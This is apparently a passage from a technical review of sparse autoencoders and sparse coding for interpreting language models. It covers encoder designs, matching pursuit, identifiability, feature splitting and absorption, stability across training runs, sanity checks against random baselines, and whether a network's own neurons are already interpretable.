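In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, including Olshausen (2026), prove a related result about probabilities. In their setting, each source is either on or off and the input is noisy. If an atom partly overlaps another, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that the atom's source is on. In the wet lawn example, suppose there is also a roof, which rain wets but a sprinkler doesn't. A wet roof should lower the probability that the sprinkler was on by an amount that depends on how wet the lawn is, but a weighted sum always gives the roof the same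 weight. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK.

O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with sparse coding on artificial data with 16 sources, three active at a time, compressed into eight dimensions. They scored each method by how closely its units tracked the true sources. When the methods had to learn both codes and dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the autoencoder. An encoder with one extra layer of 256 units used about as much computation as sparse coding but scored only slightly better than the standard encoder. Searching for better codes with the autoencoder's own dictionary didn't help much, but the same kind of search did best when the team supplied the true dictionary.

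### Matching pursuit as an encoder

Costa and colleagues replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, Mallat and Zhang's greedy search. In their autoencoder, MP-SAE, the atoms also serve as the encoder's weights, which halves the number of parameters. Each added atom can only reduce the error, so a user can stop after any number of steps.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with four one-pass designs. MP-SAE reconstructed the digits more accurately at every level of sparseness they tested. With ten active latents, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other designs levelled off. Its atoms overlapped more than those of the other dictionaries, but the atoms selected for any single image overlapped less. The first atoms selected tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. The same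 team's *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that MP-SAE also did better than existing designs at preserving the structure of an artificial tree of concepts, in which parents and children lie at right angles and siblings overlap.

Matching pursuit worked less well on language models. Chanin (2025, *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*) trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B's activations, and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders that had the same number of active latents. The MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations best in every comparison, but simple classifiers were clearly worse at detecting a concept from one or 16 of their latents.

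They also did much worse on feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses this term for cases such as a latent for words starting with S staying inactive on "short". Chanin had hoped they would do better, but absorption lowers the objective that sparse coding minimises. If "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are perpendicular directions of length 1, representing both with separate latents takes a total activity of 2, while a single latent for the combination takes 1.41. A better search will find this lower-activity solution more often. The problem here is therefore the objective, and improving the encoder can make absorption worse.

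Matching pursuit is also slow. Each step takes as much computation as a standard encoder's whole pass, and the steps can't run in parallel. Training took about 24 hours on one H100 processor, compared with about two for a standard autoencoder, and could exceed 100 hours without a cap on the number of steps. A version with a fixed 85 steps trained more than three times faster and reconstructed slightly better. Chanin calls the work "not a rigorous analysis" and still recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for practical use.

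Training can be fast even when each code is found by search. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes dictionaries that train in minutes on about a million tokens, which takes little enough computation to use them on models with 405 billion parameters. On Pythia, a family of small open models, replacing the model's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions hurt the model's performance about as little as using an autoencoder's reconstructions did, but on Gemma 2 it hurt performance substantially more.

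### Encoder or dictionary?

Inaccurate codes also make the learned dictionary worse. In the three-atom example, the one-pass encoder activated all three units for an input that was purely d₃, so the learning step would change d₁ and d₂ as well as d₃. Sparse coding would change only d₃.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the encoder's errors from the dictionary's. They trained on artificial data in which some pairs of concepts never occurred together, then tested on those pairs. With the true dictionary, a new search for each input's sparse code let a classifier reach about 97% accuracy, with up to 10,000 concepts. With a trained autoencoder's dictionary, the same search hardly improved on the autoencoder's encoder, because many atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Using the search during training worked well up to about 500 concepts,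 but at 5,000 it also failed to find the right atoms. The encoder is therefore only part of the problem, and no method in these experiments learned the right dictionary at realistic sizes.

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute more of the problem to the encoder. They trace absorption, dead latents and the splitting of one concept between several latents to its use of the same weights for every input, and report that all three decreased when they refined the encoder's output for each input or searched for a code from scratch. According to an online summary of the paper, refinement with a TopK autoencoder on Pythia cut the normalised error from 1.50 to 0.09, dead latents from 31% to 2%, and the absorption rate from 0.23 to 0.13. The summary also reports that with JumpReLU on Gemma, the absorption rate fell from 0.92 to zero.

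Those effects are large, but the starting points are odd. A normalised error of 1.50 is worse than an autoencoder would normally get by always giving the same output, so we can learn little from the comparison about well-trained autoencoders. In another test, going from five refinement steps to 50 cut the error from 0.48 to 0.05 but left absorption at about 0.11 to 0.12. Sun and colleagues propose a compromise that sorts the latents into groups by how varied their inputs are and gives each group its own one-pass encoder. On Pythia, its error of 0.43 was higher than refinement's, but its absorption rate of 0.06 was lower.

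The evidence on dead latents is more consistent. Monod (2026) argues that they arise because the best sparse code is unstable and a shallow encoder is badly suited to producing it. Chanin's MP-SAEs had no dead latents. O'Neill and colleagues also found none in a locally competitive algorithm they trained on GPT-2 Small, while 11% of the latents in their standard autoencoder were dead.

Vafaii and colleagues changed both inference and learning in their method, BeFOND, which has no encoder. It gives each latent a probability of being on and adjusts all the probabilities over ten rounds. The adjustments depend on each latent's match to the input, inhibition from overlapping latents and a leak, much like in the competitive circuit for V1. On artificial data, removing the interactions between latents hurt dictionary recovery more when the atoms overlapped more.

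BeFOND's learning rule helps the model learn rare features. Under ordinary gradient descent, a feature present in one token out of 10,000 is learned about a thousand times more slowly than one present in one out of ten. BeFOND's rule approximately cancels this difference. BeFOND needs more computation per token than a standard autoencoder, but it scored higher than the Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size after training on 50 million tokens, compared with their 8 billion.

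### Are the latents more interpretable?

Better inference nearly always improves reconstruction or recovery on artificial data. The gains in tests of interpretability on real language models are smaller and less regular:

| Method | Test | Its score | One-pass autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive algorithm, GPT-2 (O'Neill and colleagues) | predicting activity from a written description | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
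| Encoder with a hidden layer, GPT-2 (O'Neill and colleagues) | same | 0.83 | about 0.6 |
| Search in training and use, Gemma (Barin-Pacela and colleagues) | classifying texts from all latents | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| BeFOND, Gemma (Vafaii and colleagues) | classifying texts from one latent | 78.9% | 77.4% |
| BeFOND, Gemma (Vafaii and colleagues) | changing one attribute and leaving others alone | 0.83 | 0.75 |
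| Another iterative method, Gemma (Vafaii and colleagues) | classifying texts from one latent | 75.1% | 77.4% |

The largest gain came from just adding a hidden layer to the one-pass encoder, which is enough for it to compute the smaller of two numbers. However, the written descriptions relied on each latent's ten strongest activations, so the score could miss latents that respond to a mix of unrelated things at weaker activations. O'Neill and colleagues also say they hadn't tuned the competitive algorithm for data on this scale. In the third row, a classifier using Gemma's raw activations without a dictionary scored 95.6%, so the search added almost nothing to that score.

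BeFOND's results are the best evidence that explaining away helps on a language model, particularly in the test that changes one attribute, such as a city's country, without disturbing the others. But the iterative method in the bottom row, which learned its dictionary with a standard optimiser, did worse than one-pass autoencoders. Iterative inference alone evidently isn't enough, and some of BeFOND's advantage probably comes from how it learns its dictionary.

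### Missing evidence and missing feedback

A one-pass encoder also can't fill in missing input the way sparse coding does. In the three-pixel example, sparse coding predicted 0.91 for the middle pixel when that pixel was missing and 0.03 when it was observed to be dark. An encoder that uses the atoms as weights receives a zero for that pixel in both cases, so it predicts 0.61 both times. Other weights would change the prediction, but it would still be the same in both cases unless the encoder had a separate input to mark which pixels were missing.

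The lack of feedback matters less for language models than it would for an eye, since researchers can record every activation in a layer. It also makes latents easier to interpret in one respect. A V1 cell may respond to an edge that isn't there because feedback from a higher area predicts one, but an autoencoder has no higher stage to influence its latents. If a latent responds to a concept that the text never mentions, either the language model inferred the concept or overlapping atoms produced a false reading. However, the autoencoder can't use later layers or neighbouring tokens to distinguish these cases.

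One argument for keeping the encoder weak is that a more powerful method might extract features the transformer doesn't use, a worry O'Neill and colleagues attribute to Bricken's team. A neuron in the next layer does the same kind of calculation as a one-pass encoder, so it can't cleanly read a feature that only a long search can find. O'Neill and colleagues call this too restrictive, because many rounds of computation built the activations, and several later rounds could read them in steps.

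How much this matters depends on how tightly a network packs its features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million concepts with 100 active at a time. If the unknown constants in both formulas equal 1, a search would need about 920 dimensions to recover them, and a weighted sum would need about 20,000. A typical layer has about 4,096 dimensions. If a network did store that many concepts in such a layer, it would face the same problem as the researchers, because its own neurons couldn't reliably recover them all in one step.

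## Does a sparse dictionary recover the parts a system really uses?

A better encoder finds better codes for a given dictionary, but the dictionary itself may be wrong. Researchers hope that a dictionary trained on a network's activations will contain the parts that the network really computes with. This requires the model to be identifiable, meaning that the data allow only one answer. In sparse coding, an answer consists of a dictionary and a code for each input. Two answers count as the same if they differ only in the order of the atoms, or in the length of an atom with its coefficients rescaled to match.

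### When only one answer fits

Suppose first that the dictionary is known, with the atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The input (1, 1) equals both d₁ + d₂ and 0.25d₁ + 1.25d₃. Both codes use two atoms, so they are equally sparse by that count. An absolute-value penalty is lower for the second code, because its coefficients add up to 1.5 rather than 2. If the system actually built this input from d₁ and d₂, minimizing the penalty gives the wrong code, and a better search algorithm wouldn't fix that.

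An input can have more than one code here because d₃ is a mixture of d₁ and d₂, which makes the three atoms linearly dependent. Subtracting one code for an input from a different code for the same input gives a combination of atoms that adds up to zero. If each code uses at most k atoms, this combination uses at most 2k. So if every linearly dependent set has more than 2k atoms, no input can have two such codes. The size of the smallest dependent set is called the spark, and codes are guaranteed to be unique when k is less than half of it. Here the spark is 3, so only codes with a single atom are guaranteed to be unique.

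This limit is high when atoms point in unrelated directions. In BERT's 768 dimensions, the spark would typically be 769, which allows 384 active atoms. But if three atoms lie in one plane, the spark drops to 3, however many dimensions there are.

Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the same condition is enough when the dictionary is unknown, given enough varied examples. Any dictionary that rebuilds every example from at most k of its atoms must then match the original, apart from the order and scale of the atoms. One version of the proof uses k + 1 random examples for each possible set of k active atoms. With five of 100 atoms active, there are about 75 million sets, so this version needs about 450 million examples. With 20 of 3,200 active, it needs about 10⁵³. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary,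 and computer experiments have succeeded with far less data.

The theorem's other assumptions are a bigger obstacle. The data must be noise-free sums of at most k atoms, and the learned dictionary must reconstruct them perfectly. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet fell well short of perfect reconstruction. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right dictionary.

Hillar and Sommer were interested in how brain areas communicate. Only a small fraction of the neurons in one area send fibres to another, so the receiving area gets a compressed signal. If the conditions hold, that area could recover the sender's sparse code by learning its own dictionary for the signal. A correct dictionary can still look meaningless. In a demonstration with randomly compressed photographs, the learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating their coefficients with the original photographs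 produced the usual striped patches.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when a trained network keeps sparse variables in a form that dictionary learning could recover. They consider a classifier whose correct labels depend on a linear compression of the variables. If the network has enough dimensions and reaches the lowest possible training loss, the part of its activations that affects the output is a linear function of the variables. Sparse coding can then recover them if the compression matrix's spark (the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent) is more than twice the number of active variables. If the network has too few dimensions, the best encoding is generally nonlinear and this guarantee fails.

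In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a dictionary learned without labels gave a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time, and clearly less when more were active. They think the largest gap between their theory and real data is that a true set of sparse variables may not exist.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong atoms

In 1996, Olshausen and Field's program recovered the atoms of simple artificial images. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues set a harder test, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct average number active.

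When all the directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK autoencoder recovered only three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. The team then made some directions much rarer than others, as seems to be true of features in real networks. All four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

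The test may exaggerate the problem for large models. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active ones would disturb a match by roughly 0.45. For 100 random atoms in Gemma 2 2B, the disturbance was about 0.2. But real features occur together in ways the test leaves out, which could make them harder to separate.

### Latents that split and merge

A larger dictionary can replace one latent with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Trenton Bricken's team found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that a larger dictionary replaced with three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. This complicates the idea that a network has a fixed list of features, because a large enough dictionary should then eventually have nothing left to add.

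Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error because they captured information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others duplicated existing latents, so they increased the error unless they replaced those latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The error was still falling at the largest size, so no dictionary in the series was complete.

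Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six latents can describe every coloured shape by activating two at a time. A dictionary with nine can give each combination its own latent, so that "blue square" activates only one. As with absorption, the sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary because fewer latents are active, even if the network never treats blue squares as a unit.

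To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary, which represented each atom with about four of 2,304 latents. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with E. From descriptions of the parts alone, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts are therefore meaningful, but they may not be the basic ones. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and because it is also a sparse dictionary, it has the same tendency to split and merge.

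Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, under an absolute-value penalty with no negative coefficients, an optimal dictionary can't contain one latent that is active only when another is, unless their atoms point the same way. All labradors are dogs, so a "labrador" latent can't coexist with a "dog" latent that responds to every dog. The dictionary must either split "dog" into narrower latents or leave "dog" inactive for labradors. This holds however the network represents dogs, so a missing hierarchy in the dictionary isn't evidence that the network lacks one. With unlimited latents, splitting continues until every separate direction in the data can have its own atom.

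The theory assumes a perfect optimum and leaves out the limits of a one-pass encoder. Even so, a standard GPT-2 autoencoder had no violations of Dorrell's test in about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of web text it was trained on. It did have violations on computer code and on French and German text. One latent that responded to islands and beaches in web text responded to nested indentation in code, so a label that is accurate for one kind of text can be useless for another.

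### Different random starts

An autoencoder's weights start out random. If the data fully determined the dictionary, and training always found it, the starting point wouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random start. They called a latent shared if it had a partner in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, for both the encoder weights and the atom. (Cosine similarity is the overlap of two directions after scaling them to length 1.)

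Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, trained from different random starts, shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents had accurate labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Someone with only one dictionary could not tell that this latent depended on the random start.

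Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less pessimistic picture, based on 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents for GPT-2. A latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average. The higher figure may reflect the different model, the smaller dictionaries and a looser standard that compared only the atoms. The design of the autoencoder also made a large difference. In this table, "stable" latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%:

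| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

Longer training helped only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable.

Removing a set of stable latents from the reconstruction also harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team removed more unstable latents because they are active less often. Stable latents also tend to have more very strong activations, which may explain some of the difference in harm. Among the labels for unstable latents, 39% mentioned part of a word, compared with 11% for stable ones.

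Together, the unstable atoms covered much the same part of the activation space from run to run. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in 32 dimensions from 80 atoms that pointed in all directions and 20 that lay in a single plane, with eight active at a time. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The uniqueness condition would lead one to expect this. The 80 atoms alone would typically have a spark of 33, which guarantees uniqueness with up to 16 active atoms, but any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent. The data therefore determine the plane but not the atoms within it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

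Finding the same latents in every training run is also limited evidence that the system uses them. If the objective itself rewards a "dog" latent that doesn't activate on labradors, that latent could appear in every run.

### Quantities without separate parts

Some of what a system represents has no natural division into parts. The orientation of an edge, for example, can take any value, and V1 covers the range with many cells that have slightly different preferred orientations and overlapping responses. Olshausen and Field's atoms cover the range in the same way. In GPT-2, a group of latents represents the days of the week, and the activations reconstructed from them form a loop.

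A circle shows why a sparse dictionary has no preferred number of units for such a quantity. Place atoms of length 1 at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, and rebuild each point on the circle exactly from the two nearest atoms. The average sum of the coefficients is:

| Atoms around the circle | Average sum of coefficients |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

Adding atoms always lowers the penalty, but by less and less as the sum approaches 1. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that autoencoders divide a circle into finer arcs as they gain latents, and that this may leave fewer latents for rarer features. A larger dictionary could therefore use its extra latents for finer versions of what it already represents. Rotating all the atoms by the same angle leaves the averages unchanged, so training runs with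 different random starts can divide the same circle at different places.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways a sparse autoencoder can capture a continuous quantity. A small group of atoms can span the whole space in which the quantity varies, or many latents can each cover a small part of its range. The researchers find that real autoencoders mix the two in a fragmented way, which they call dilution. Someone who inspects these latents one at a time could easily mistake pieces of one quantity for separate concepts.

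Counting latents can't show how many features a network has, because the number of latents that cover a circle depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose. In V1, by contrast, the number of cells that cover orientation is a fact about the animal, since later neurons receive those cells' spikes.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a readable label shows that a latent captures something the network has learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the team measured how well the labels predicted which words would activate the latents.

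In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when the team replaced the input with fresh random numbers each time a word occurred. One explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, since most words are rare, and random layers largely preserve it. The autoencoder can then find readable parts of the text without finding anything the network learned.

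But latents in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, whereas those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. The experiment shows that average label scores can't be used as evidence of learned features. Gerasimov and colleagues' measure distinguishes the two kinds of network better. When they randomised GPT-2's weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many labels still scored well.

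Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, each atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary | Atoms kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
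| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Atoms that stay "near random" can still learn a lot. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting direction. Random directions in this model barely overlap, so 0.6 is far more than chance would produce.

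Keeping the atoms completely fixed gives a cleaner control. Fixed atoms explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on changing facts, so learned directions help. But in at least one setting, fixed atoms detected concepts as well as ordinary ones, with both scoring 0.70. The encoder could still learn when to activate each latent, and with 73,728 latents, one may fit a given concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

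### Comparisons with simple probes

A dictionary might miss the network's own parts and still be useful. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing classifiers built on latents with ordinary probes. They tested them with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data, because readable latents ought to help in those conditions. The latent-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to the standard methods brought no consistent improvement. In the same year, a Google DeepMind team found that simple probes detected harmful requests in unfamiliar data better than classifiers built on a few latents.

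These results matter to anyone who wants to monitor a model for a known concept, but they are weaker evidence of whether a dictionary found the right parts, because only the probe learns from labelled examples. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, only that the activations contain enough information to detect it.

Given the doubts about recovery, Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. Barez and colleagues similarly advise treating latents as one valid approximate description of the activations rather than as the network's true features. They also describe attempts to train the language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the atoms at right angles. This makes the code much easier to identify, but the dictionary then describes the altered model rather than the original.

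### What interventions add

Reconstruction, sparsity and labels describe a network's activations, but researchers have to change the activations to find out what the network does with them. Barez and colleagues propose three checks. Removing a latent should remove its concept from the model's output (necessity), activating it alone should produce the concept (sufficiency), and other concepts should stay the same (specificity).

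Splitting and absorption make the results harder to interpret. If the "dog" latent is inactive for labradors, removing it won't stop the model from writing about labradors, even if the model uses a single direction for all dogs. The latent then fails the necessity check because the dictionary divided the concept badly.

A dictionary can also pass a test without recovering the parts a system really uses. In the fact-changing test, researchers replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for the city. A training procedure picks which latents to replace, so the score measures how well the whole selection works rather than any one latent. A large set of random directions can combine to produce many different changes, which is probably why even completely fixed atoms did fairly well.

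Interventions therefore need controls. When Shin and colleagues stimulated cells that signal illusory bars, they also stimulated, for comparison, equally selective cells that signal something else. A similar control for a latent would be a direction from a random dictionary that is active about as often and as strongly as the latent. If removing the latent has a larger and more specific effect than removing the control, the network's output depends on activity along the latent's direction.

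Removing a latent, like clamping it, doesn't show whether the network treats its direction as a unit. Removing a "blue square" latent would disrupt the model's handling of blue squares whether the model represents the combination as a whole or the colour and shape separately. Researchers could change the colour and the shape one at a time, then both together. If the joint change had no effect beyond those of the two separate changes, the combined latent would not be needed to explain what the network does.

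## Are an artificial network's own neurons already sparse and readable?

Physiologists learn what V1 represents by recording from its cells. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders don't interpret a network's own neurons directly, because they assume that most are too polysemantic. If that assumption is wrong, the natural counterpart of a V1 cell is one of the network's own neurons, and a learned dictionary is only another description of what those neurons do.

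In 2023, the evidence suggested that most individual neurons were not interpretable. Trenton Bricken's team rated the neurons of its one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata cites both figures but argues that they misrepresent modern networks. Some other researchers reached similar conclusions in 2026, while others disagreed.

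### What a neuron computes

Most of this work concerns the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes each token separately. In many current models, an MLP neuron has two sets of input weights, v and w. For an input x, it calculates

g = v·x and u = w·x

a = f(g) × u

The function f(g) is close to g when g is well above zero and close to 0 when g is well below, so g acts as a gate that lets u through. The neuron then adds its activation a, times a fixed vector d, to the residual stream. With v = (1, 0), w = (0, 1) and a common choice of f, the results are:

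| Input | g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| (−3, 3) | −3 | 3 | −0.4 |
| (−3, −3) | −3 | −3 | 0.4 |

Two patterns at right angles to each other drive this neuron strongly. One makes it add a large amount of d, and the other makes it subtract the same amount. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that real gated neurons behave roughly like this at high activations, so they treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. Cammarata calls the two signs a neuron's poles.

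The MLP's output is the sum of all these contributions, a₁d₁ + … + aₙdₙ, which has the same form as a dictionary and its code. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons that write to 4,096 dimensions, so this built-in dictionary is overcomplete. But the network learned it while training to predict text, with no penalty on the number of active neurons, so we have to measure whether the code is sparse.

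### Circuits made of neurons

Samuel Marks's team needed far more neurons than latents to explain how a small model matches verbs to subjects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output instead of its activations. Each number in the output mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. The activations are more natural units because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately.

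Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence. One kind began with phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences, each pair having one singular and one plural subject, to estimate how much each neuron influenced the choice of verb. They then left the most influential neurons unchanged, set the rest to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs.

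Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits built from latents. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap. It freezes the network's nonlinear steps at their values for one input, which makes the rest of the calculation easy to trace. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all the preference, and averaging them out removed nearly all of it. (A neuron that matters at two word positions counts twice.) The comparison somewhat favored the autoencoders, because their circuits could include the error that the latents left unexplained.

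To check whether the neurons in a small circuit are readable, Arora and colleagues asked a version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier analysis of a different model, using cross-layer transcoders, had found the same six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

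These interventions are good evidence that some neurons function as described. They don't show how common such neurons are, because the researchers chose the 23 by hand from a much longer list.

### Was polysemanticity misread?

Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons are readable. One of the best-known examples of apparent superposition comes from the image classifier InceptionV1, where Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 that a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons for later ones to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

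InceptionV1's last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If networks combined unrelated things when they ran out of neurons, the small versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

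Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new responses that grow out of its old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

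The 90% figure counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron that responds to one thing with positive activations and to something unrelated with negative ones counts as two clean poles, though an older study might have called it polysemantic. The figure also depends on the cutoff below which the audit ignores activations, and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Knowing how a neuron developed can make its responses look related without making them predictable. For example, someone told only that a neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself".

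### Predicting a neuron from its description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tests whether descriptions can predict what neurons do. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The MLP in such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron after experimenting with it. Given only the description, another model could distinguish, with 95% accuracy, a passage that activated the neuron from random text. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

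The 95% comes from an easy test. Random text is seldom about Colorado, so even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would separate the two kinds of passage. Passages about Utah would better test whether the description is precise. The simulation result is stronger evidence because it measures how much of the neuron's effect on the model the description captures.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later parts of the network used its output. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes", each with a different role in the computation. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic.

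These results may depend on the texts used. In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the researchers used and suggests testing on nonsense, patterns invented for a single prompt, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Dorrell found a similar weakness in labels for latents. Descriptions that work only on ordinary text would be least reliable for the unusual behaviour that safety researchers most want to understand.

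### How many neurons does each token need?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity by keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts for every token and setting the others to zero. The model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. From a starting loss of 2, that rise would lower the typical probability a model gives the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The model can therefore predict almost as well using only 7.8% of these neurons on any one token.

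inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary "dense" models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the *number* needed rose in every family:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
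|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

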